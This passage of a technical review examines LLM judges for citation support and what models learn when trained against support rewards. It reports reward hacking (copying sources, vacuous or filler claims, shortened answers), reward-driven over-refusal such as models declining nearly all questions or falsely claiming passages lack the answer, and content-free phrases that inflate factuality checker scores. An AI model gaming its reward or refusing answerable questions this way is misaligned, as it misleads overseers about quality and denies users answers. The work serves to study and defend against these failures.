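Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the rejection of good citations. They base this on how often the judges rejected deliberately altered claims, which ranged from about 86% for the subtlest changes to nearly 100% for claims turned into their opposite. The conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more than three times as many bad citations as it rejected good ones. Many of those bad citations were probably attached to unaltered claims that the cited page didn't support. Such mismatches are harder to spot than planted errors, and they are what a grader will usually see.

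Only 18.4% of the pairs were supported, far fewer than in most reports from commercial models. The last row of the table shows that if 60% were supported and each judge kept its error rates, two judges that look equal here would differ widely. All the pairs also come from a single report. It covers 25 topics, but one report isn't enough to tell how well the judges would do on other styles of writing or citing.

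The reference labels may favour two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, because both were among the six language models that first labelled the pairs. A person then reviewed every label and settled the disputed ones. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Opus came first on support. On the disputed pairs, where the person's decision counted most, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus on support.

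Agreement between models is poor evidence that either is right. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with human labels. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) found a similar gap with legal citations. Two judges from different companies had a kappa of 0.68, but when a person labelled a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, their agreement with the judge was below the minimum kappa of 0.55 that the study had set in advance. Much of the disagreement was about whether links worked, but leaving those claims out raised kappa only to 0.52.

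### Working back from a measured rate

A judge's errors distort the measured support rate predictably. Suppose that 60% of a system's citations are truly supported, and that the judge has a false negative rate of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Of every 100 citations, it accepts 42 of the 60 supported ones and 2 of the 40 unsupported ones. The measured rate is therefore 44%, which is 16 percentage points too low.

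If the error rates are known, the calculation can run backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the example, this gives (0.44 − 0.05)/0.65, or 0.60.

The same judge would also shrink the measured gap between two systems, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.5. The better system would still rank first if each of the judge's two error rates were the same for both systems, but a judge that was stricter with one system's style could reverse the order.

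*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. With a false negative rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.40, the denominator is only 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the estimate by ten. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives a related warning about judges that look for defects. If a judge finds only a fifth of them, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of about 50%, and the builder can learn almost nothing from a reported rate near zero.

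### Sentences without content

An average error rate describes a checker on ordinary text, but an optimizer will search for text the checker gets wrong. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) searched for such text. They took the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, and wrote a second phrase stating that the summary followed from the document. Neither phrase contains any fact from the source.

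Adding one of these phrases to the end of a summary raised the scores of most of the specialised checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors by hand. On four checkers, including MiniCheck, the phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the summaries they replaced. In one extreme case, MiniCheck gave the claim that water has "structural memory" a score of 0.005 on its own and 0.49 with the fragment after it.

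The effect could easily raise a false claim's score above a threshold. Splitting the text and checking each claim separately would stop the phrase from raising that score, but the phrase might then count as an extra supported claim unless the claim extractor discards it.

The phrases hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, the prompted LLM. That model is old, and nobody appears to have repeated this exact test on models from 2026. A builder can run the test on any checker in a few minutes by adding the phrases to a hundred claims and comparing the scores before and after.

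### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

An LLM judge has a different weakness, which is that it may rely on what it learned in training instead of the cited source. For example, it might accept the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany even when the citation leads to a document about the city's nightlife.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements. GPT-4o-mini scored a summary that matched the altered article and a true summary that contradicted it. It wrongly scored the true summary higher in 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases.

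Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a much larger effect in a related task. Thirteen judges graded answers to quiz questions against a reference answer, which the team had sometimes replaced with a wrong one. The judges were supposed to follow the reference even when it was wrong. The table shows how much their accuracy fell on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

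| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

When the replacement matched what the judge already believed, the drop almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the judges' own knowledge was the cause. Larger models of the same kind were no better, and Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. A stricter instruction helped GPT-4o only partly, reducing the drop on one set from 37 points to 23. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the drop on the science questions from 49 points to 66.

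In all these experiments, the source contradicts what the judge knows. In citation checking, the more common problem is probably a source that doesn't mention the well-known fact it is cited for, and the results don't show how often judges accept such citations.

Newer judges seem less affected by conflicts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote sentences from true data and from deliberately false data, and Kimi K3 scored how faithful the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average score was 0.05 lower for the false data. With a DeepSeek judge, the difference was 0.18. Some of either difference could reflect real mistakes in the sentences.

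A good prompt is still an easy precaution. In their clinical test, Zhang and colleagues instructed the judge to use no outside knowledge and to treat the user's question as context, never as evidence. The judge had to mark the whole claim as contradicted if it found any contradiction, and to choose the lower verdict when two seemed equally justified.

### Calibrating a checker on a labelled sample

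Since results transfer so poorly, a builder has to measure the checker's errors on citations from the system it will grade. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling about 200 citations that the checker has flagged, but a random sample is safer because a sample of only flagged citations misses the bad ones that the checker accepts.

People should label the sample without seeing the checker's verdicts, using a written rule for partial support. Both they and the checker should read the whole cited passage. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting passages off at a fixed length inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Their own checker read long passages in overlapping sections and accepted a claim if any one section supported it, so it could wrongly reject a claim whose support was split between distant sections.

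The builder can then run several checkers on the sample and calculate both error rates for each. Reading the rejected citations also helps, because they may show a pattern that the error rates don't. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a test of RAGAS, a widely used measure in which a language model checks an answer's statements against the retrieved text. RAGAS marked down all 20 answers, including five that the author judged faultless. Among other things, it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, so a grader that did the same would lower a model's score for admitting ignorance.

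Two hundred labels give only rough error rates. If 40 of the citations are unsupported and the checker accepts four of those, its measured false positive rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. Citations from the same report also tend to resemble one another, which widens the range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole papers instead of single items to calculate its margins of error.

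Next comes the threshold. Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction, which needs only the scores of the unsupported citations in the sample. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, the builder sorts those scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

where n is the number of scores. With 100 unsupported citations, k is 91, and the checker flags every citation that scores no higher than the 91st. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall at any of the 101 possible places in the ranking, so the chance of catching it is at least 91/101, or just over 90%. The extra one in the formula matters most in small samples. With 25 unsupported citations, a threshold set without it caught only 85%.

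This guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble those in the sample. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported claims, using passages from the same paper that had nothing to do with the claim. The same threshold caught only 37% of 71 claims that people had labelled as unsupported even though the passage was on the right subject. Planted errors and random passages are therefore a poor substitute for a system's real mistakes. Resetting the threshold on the harder claims restored the 90% catch rate, but the checker would then have flagged about 46% of all citations in use. At that rate, the builder needs a better checker or human reviewers.

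The sample size also matters because the method depends on the number of unsupported citations in the sample. If only one citation in ten is unsupported, a random sample of 200 labelled citations will contain only about 20 unsupported ones. The simplest remedy is to label more citations.

Finally, the builder can use the labels to correct the checker's reported support rates. The Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse one set of error rates for several systems, provided those rates are the same for all of them. If that seems doubtful, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative, PPI++, which needs labels from each system. In its simplest form, PPI++ takes the support rate that people found in the sample, adds the checker's rate on all citations, and subtracts the checker's rate on the sample. If people found 58% support in the sample, and the checker found 42% there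 and 44% overall, the corrected rate is 60%.

The labels go out of date when the system, the subject or the checker changes. Training against the checker changes the system at every step, so error rates measured before training may soon be too low.

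## What models learn when trained against a support check

A support check can be accurate on every sentence and still make a poor reward. If the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the sources support, a model can raise it by writing more reliable sentences, but also by copying from the sources, leaving out anything doubtful, or writing sentences with too little content to be wrong. In recent experiments, trained models mostly used the last three methods, which are easier.

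### Why copying pays

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that receive a question and a few retrieved passages, then write an answer of several sentences. They call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words fall within word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. If the passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, the reward is

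R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

Let ρ be the copied share, n_c/n. The authored share is then 1 − ρ, so

R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

When copied sentences have a higher support rate than sentences the model writes itself, the reward R rises linearly with the share of copied sentences, ρ. If the support rates are 0.95 for copied sentences and 0.80 for the model's own, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 raises R from 0.86 to 0.905, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

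The gap between the two rates is large. When the untrained model Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. On the open-ended questions of ELI5, it rejected 23.9% and 3.0%. Part of the gap could arise because the checker accepts familiar wording more readily, but human labels on about 131,000 sentences from other models show the same pattern, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

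A model also gains by staying close to the source without copying it. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers from an untrained model also increased copying, for every model and every set of questions they tried.

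### Shorter and emptier answers

Besides copying, a model can raise its reward by dropping the sentence least likely to be supported, because R is an average. If three sentences have chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 of being supported, the expected reward is 0.85. With only the first sentence, it would be 0.95.

A model can also write vacuous sentences that the question alone is enough to support. If someone asks who sang a certain song, a checker has little reason to reject "The song was released." Such a sentence can be rewarded even when the checker makes no mistake, whereas the content-free phrases that Ramprasad and Wallace used raised scores by causing checker errors.

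Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support reward in several ways. They prompted the model to answer in its own words. The table shows the results on ASQA. Its last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
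| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO came close to the maximum reward while the answers got much worse. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no authored sentence, up from 15%. Copying alone can't explain the whole rise in reward. At the support rates above, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 95.8, so the model must also have learned which sentences were most likely to pass the check, and a 14-word answer has room for only one or two sentences.

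The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues argue that no other penalty strength would have solved this. In theory, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score and β is the penalty strength, and then rescales. With their β of 0.04, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1.0 is about 150 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.8, whether the higher score comes from good writing or from a shortcut. A larger β reduces the gain from both. Apart from leaving the penalty out, they didn't test other strengths in training.

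The copy penalty subtracted λ times the share of copied words. They set λ to the measured gap in support, 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would score no higher than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell, but the model began to refuse instead. It declined nearly two-thirds of the ASQA questions, usually saying that the passages did not contain the answer. The reward was 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals. Many were probably false, since an LLM judge found that, across all the models and question sets, the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of the cases where a model trained with the copy penalty refused.

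DPO, which trained the model on pairs of answers ranked by the same reward, also increased copying. Even when the two answers in every pair had copied almost equally, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. The preference for better-supported answers was enough to make the model copy more of the passages' wording.

Different models seem to find different shortcuts. With plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B's share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. It ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made." and received a reward of 99.8, but its text contained only 0.5% of the expected answers. Someone monitoring only the copying rate would have thought training was going well.

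*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave each step of a model's reasoning 1 point if a checker found it faithful to the source text and −1 if not. Here too, models began to write vacuous steps, which were correct but added no information. The remedy was to penalize steps without new information. However, a penalty for resembling any earlier step would build up over a long chain of reasoning and punish useful steps on the same subject.

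### Paying only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, which depends on three tests.

The copy test gives a copied sentence 0, however well the passages support it. The vacuity test runs the support checker with the question in place of the passages. If the checker's estimated probability of support is at least one half, the sentence needs no evidence and also gets 0. A sentence that passes both tests goes to the support test, which uses the real passages. If the checker's probability p is one half or less, the sentence gets 0. Otherwise its credit is

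1 + log₂ p

This comes to 0.26 for p = 0.6, 0.85 for p = 0.9 and 1 for p = 1. A sentence that barely passes therefore scores much lower than one with p close to 1.

Only the vacuity test is a surface-feature check, since it doesn't use the sources. The copy test just matches strings of words, but it matches them against the source passages, so it isn't a surface-feature check.

The other change is that Authored-Sentence Credit applies GRPO's calculation to the sentences of all eight answers together, using their credits as the scores. Each sentence then becomes more or less likely based on its own credit. Ordinary GRPO compares whole answers, so every sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, including the bad ones.

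Pham and colleagues give an example of two three-sentence answers. The passages support everything in answer A, but one of its sentences is copied. Answer B has two supported sentences that are not copied and one unsupported sentence. If the checker is certain of every verdict, the adjustments are as follows.

| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, two authored and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
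| A, one copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| B, two authored and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| B, one authored and unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and two good sentences less likely. On real samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have raised the probability of 72% of the copied sentences it affected, 76% of the good authored ones and 59% of the vacuous ones. At this stage, it neither favours copying nor does much to discourage it.

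A sentence that fails any test provably gets the lowest adjustment in its group. If any other sentence in the group earned credit, this adjustment is negative, which makes the failing sentence less likely. In a group with an average credit of 0.67, a supported sentence with a credit of 0.26 also becomes less likely. So do sentences with no claim to support, such as "An example will make this clearer", although DR Tulu's reward gave them full marks.

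### How well it worked

The team trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 3,689 questions. It tested them on five question sets, three of which were not used in training, for a total of 20 combinations of model and question set. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The table shows averages for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" compares sentence with sentence but has no copy or vacuity test.

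| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 82% | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% | 12% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% | 0.2% |

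The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, because the model hardly writes anything. An error rate is informative only alongside a count of what the model still writes. The new method did best on the two measures combined. At the median of the 20 combinations, it cut the error rate of authored sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

Two people labelled one authored sentence per answer for 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which version of Llama-3.1-8B had written it. They judged 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. That is a reduction of about 25%, smaller than the 38% reduction given by Gemma's verdicts for the same model and questions. The absolute rates are even less certain, because a sentence counted as an error only when Gemma rejected it with near certainty. On ELI5, Gemma rejected 6% of the untrained Qwen model's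 authored sentences, while another checker rejected 29%.

The 46% also overstates how much more a reader learns. On the three question sets with reference answers, the share of key points that the models covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Many of the new authored sentences probably restate what the model would otherwise have copied. Two LLM judges comparing whole answers were evenly split between the trained and untrained models. They rated the model trained with the simpler sentence reward only slightly lower, so the extra tests affect where the sentences come from more than they affect overall quality.

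Both tests have an effect. Removing the copy test from the Qwen3.5-9B run raised the share of copied words to 33%, above the untrained model's. Removing the vacuity test raised the vacuous share from 13% to 19% and the error rate on expert-written questions from 3.7% to 7.5%.

A model could evade the copy test by changing a few words in each sentence, since a close paraphrase counts as authored. So far this doesn't seem to have happened. The trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer of Qwen3.5-9B's sentences fell just under the copying threshold. Longer training might change that. There is also no test for repetition, so a model could write the same supported fact several times and get credit each time.

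Refusals are a clearer weakness. The reward gives no credit for an honest refusal, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly declined. On those questions, the judge usually preferred the refusal. In some settings, readers want copied text. The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, for example, required a word-for-word quote for every claim. A reward that favours quotation may suit that task, as long as something else checks that the quote is the right one.

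### Rewards that count true claims

Many training rewards work with claims instead of sentences and look for evidence on the web instead of in cited passages. The best-known recent example comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Their grader, VeriScore, extracts the checkable claims from an answer, runs a web search for each one and asks a language model whether the results support it. If the search results support S of the T claims, the main part of the reward is

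S / (1 + T)

The extra 1 avoids dividing by zero when there are no claims. It also discourages very short answers, since a single correct claim scores 0.50 and ten correct claims score 0.91.

But this reward rises with every additional true claim, whatever the claim is about. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten trivial true claims, the score rises to 18/21, or 0.86, even though the two errors remain. Removing the 1 added to the denominator would not help much, because the plain share of supported claims also rises, from 0.80 to 0.90. These additions are filler claims, which evidence supports but which don't help answer the question.

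Chen and colleagues saw this happen early on. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to give a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore added two terms:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The term with λ rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant. Any answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table shows how each term affected Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o chose between the trained and untrained models' answers.

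| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| S/(1 + T) only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| With both (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest share of supported claims and no relevance term did worst in GPT-4o's judgments. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general statements. The detail term had a surprisingly large effect for a weight of 0.01, since going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds only about 0.007 to the reward. Some of that effect may be chance variation between runs.

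The main model uses the relevance term but not the detail term. Its share of supported claims was 23.1 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, it made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. These are impressive gains for an 8-billion-parameter model without access to a search engine, but only automatic graders checked the answers. The training reward and the final test also both used versions of VeriScore, though these ran on different models.

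The relevance term is also fairly weak protection. It can add at most 0.1, whereas the ten trivial truths in the example above added 0.13, so a model could lose the relevance comparison and still get a higher total score. The term worked on average in these runs, but because of this gap it might stop working under longer training.

### All or nothing

One way to keep filler from raising the reward is to score the answer as a whole instead of averaging over its claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that is 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with two errors therefore scores 0 even if it also contains ten trivial truths.

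Rewarding an answer only when every claim is right gives the model a stronger reason to say little. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 20 claims 36% of the time. The design relies on a KL penalty to keep the model from shortening its answers, but the results from Pham and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a KL penalty is enough.

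In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward. Their score combined the share of claims that were supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
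| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward has a clear advantage, and only Llama, the model Chen and colleagues had used, improved much. Luo and colleagues tested these rewards for comparison with their own method, so they may not have tuned them as carefully, and their score doesn't test for filler.

Their own method makes the model label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and keep mainly the reliable ones in its answer. In an efficiency test on the three Qwen models, this cut the length of the answers by 56% to 63%, while the combined score rose. So shorter answers aren't always a sign of gaming; it depends on whether the model dropped its errors or its content. Methods that taught models to refuse when unsure did far worse on the same score, averaging between 24 and 44.

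### An attempt to reproduce five methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce the method of Chen and colleagues and four others. They could not fully reproduce any of the five in its original set-up. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B and compared the results on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. No method was significantly better overall than the model without this training.

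Two gains on the longer tasks were statistically significant, and both appeared only after the team filtered out irrelevant claims. The method of Chen and colleagues gained 0.017 on biographies, on a score from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with the amount of detail. The other gain came from a method called FAITH, which answered requests for a biography with about three words. Its claims were more often right, but it averaged less than one supported claim per biography.

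The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method had only a fraction of the training, so the comparison is much less informative about the method than it first appears.

| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 3,700 | 400 |
| Weights trained | all | a small added adapter |
| Claims supported, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Claims supported, general requests | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
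| Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |

In the reproduction, the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run can't show whether a higher reward brings better answers. Amatya and colleagues say that, with a tenth of the original budget, the run isn't a test of the method. They also left out the relevance term by mistake, but a second run that included it gave similar results. The reproduction therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original claims, and the partial gain that Luo and colleagues found on Llama is perhaps the better independent evidence.

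The study gives stronger evidence about which answers earn a high reward. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model trained without the relevance term generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by claims that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and the names of some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the main part of the reward. The answer to a request about a humorist called Shaolin gave facts about the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Across all the biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

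Filler claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from this method, the lowest rate among the methods that gave full answers. The highest was 46%. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and the trained one about 1.1. So the study shows that the reward would favour filler, but not that 400 training steps taught the model to write it. The filter that identified filler was also too strict. When two people reviewed a sample and agreed on a label, they confirmed only 55% of the claims the filter had marked irrelevant.

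### When refusing pays

Amatya and colleagues also found a clear case of refusal. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer, along with smaller terms for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for trying is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below two-thirds. A small model is right only a few per cent of the time on hard questions, so it should nearly always refuse them.

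Four of the team's five training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. The fifth, which ended with a refusal rate of only 0.2%, began with supervised training and used the lower learning rate given in the paper. The other four lacked one or the other. The same reward therefore led to opposite behaviour depending on the starting point and the learning rate. Fixing an error in how the code read the model's reasoning made no difference to the collapse into refusal.

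When accuracy is measured without counting refusals, it can rise even though a model answers fewer questions correctly. This happened with the released KnowRL model. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult short questions, its reported accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. The original model refused 10% of the questions and got nine right, while the trained model refused 93% and got two right.

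FAITH's three-word biographies, by contrast, came from the supervised stage, in which the model imitated short answers from quiz data. Average length fell from 274 words in the untrained model to 3 after that stage, and reinforcement learning left it at 3. Likewise, most of the drop in accuracy on short questions, for both FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues, happened before reinforcement learning began. Someone who compared only the first and last models would have blamed the reward.

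### Counting only informative and distinct claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that discards trivial and repeated claims before a grader counts any. The filter fits between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them.

The builder first lists a few statements that are true of nearly everything in the subject area. For biographies, these include that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model then estimates how probable each extracted claim is, given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so surprising claims weigh more. A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 3.9. Claims that follow from the list drop out.

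Next, an entailment model compares the remaining claims with each other. The filter selects claims so that none follows from another and their total weight is as large as possible. Suppose a text about Brook Taylor yields the claims that he was a mathematician, that he was an English mathematician, and that he published a book in 1715. The first claim follows from the second, so the filter keeps only the second and the claim about the book. To guard against bad extraction, the filter also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they were extracted from. The usual checker then checks the selected claims, and the score is the share that evidence supports.

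The weights also stop a model from getting partial credit by asserting contradictory outcomes. For example, a model with no information about how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and tails. If this were split into two claims, one of them would be true. The filter instead selects the combined claim, which is false, because it is less probable and therefore more informative.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. The table compares FActScore, a common measure of the share of supported claims, with and without the filter.

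| Biographies by | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, contains very little information about most people. Without the filter, it still scored far higher than normal biographies by a much better model. The filter cut its score to almost nothing, while the normal biographies lost only about four points. Normal answers lost more in medicine, falling from 83.4% to 71.3% on a similar measure.

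In the earlier example, a perfect filter would remove the ten trivial truths and return the reward to 0.73. It would be less effective on the answer about the Shaolin Temple, whose location and age would probably count as informative because nobody could guess them from the statement that Shaolin is a person. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues offer an optional test that uses a language model to classify each sentence as relevant or not, but the builder then depends on that model's judgment.

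The filter doesn't prevent copying, because a copied sentence can be informative, distinct and well supported. It also doesn't prevent models from shortening answers, since an answer with one safe but specific fact scores 100%. The filter adds some computation, because comparing 30 claims with one another in both directions takes 870 calls to the entailment model, but that model is small and can run many comparisons at once.

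Jiang and colleagues tested Core on text written to exploit the old score, but did not use it as a training reward. A model trained against Core could learn to exploit the new score instead, by producing claims that the probability model wrongly rates as surprising, or rewordings of one fact that the entailment model fails to classify as equivalent.

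## What a support check cannot see

Even a support checker that made no mistakes would pass some bad answers, because it compares each claim only with the source cited for it. The source may be wrong, or the model may not have used it. Claims that are each supported can still mislead when read together, and the checker can't detect claims the answer leaves out.

### Unreliable sources

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not make truth part of their standard for attribution, and they expect a separate measure to rate the source. Comparing a statement with its source is much easier than establishing whether the statement is true.

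*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a supported answer can still be false. The paper's model, GopherCite, backed each answer with a quotation from a web page, and a constraint on its output kept the quotations word for word. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, they judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original model, which gave no quotations, was less informative but more often truthful (31.0% of answers, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite).

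Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that has to quote a source has no evidence for the true answer. GopherCite did answer correctly that people use all of their brain, because articles debunking the 10% myth exist. A reward for support therefore favours a false answer that has a supporting page over a true answer that doesn't. Newer models trained with such a reward would face the same incentive.

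Models that search the web also find pages of doubtful origin. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract the text of 19,154 cited pages, and a detector classified about 16% as machine-written. The share ranged from 7% of ChatGPT's sources to 28% of Copilot's. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. But a machine-written page can be accurate, so these figures don't show how many answers were wrong.

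A support check can pass a false answer when the source page is itself false. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records a journalist's experiment in which both chatbots repeated claims from a page he had made up, which presented him as a champion hot-dog eater. A support check would have passed these answers because the page did contain the claim. According to Gizmodo, Claude did not pick up the claim, at least at first, and Google's answer later changed. Fake shops create a similar problem. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) describes a company's test in which 4% to 15% of answers, depending on the chatbot, showed shoppers a risky site. Such a site's own pages would support the claim that it sells a given brand.

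In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), however, six chatbots answered 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and corrected the narrative about three-quarters of the time. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones. NPR also cites a working paper which found that AI tools do worse on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

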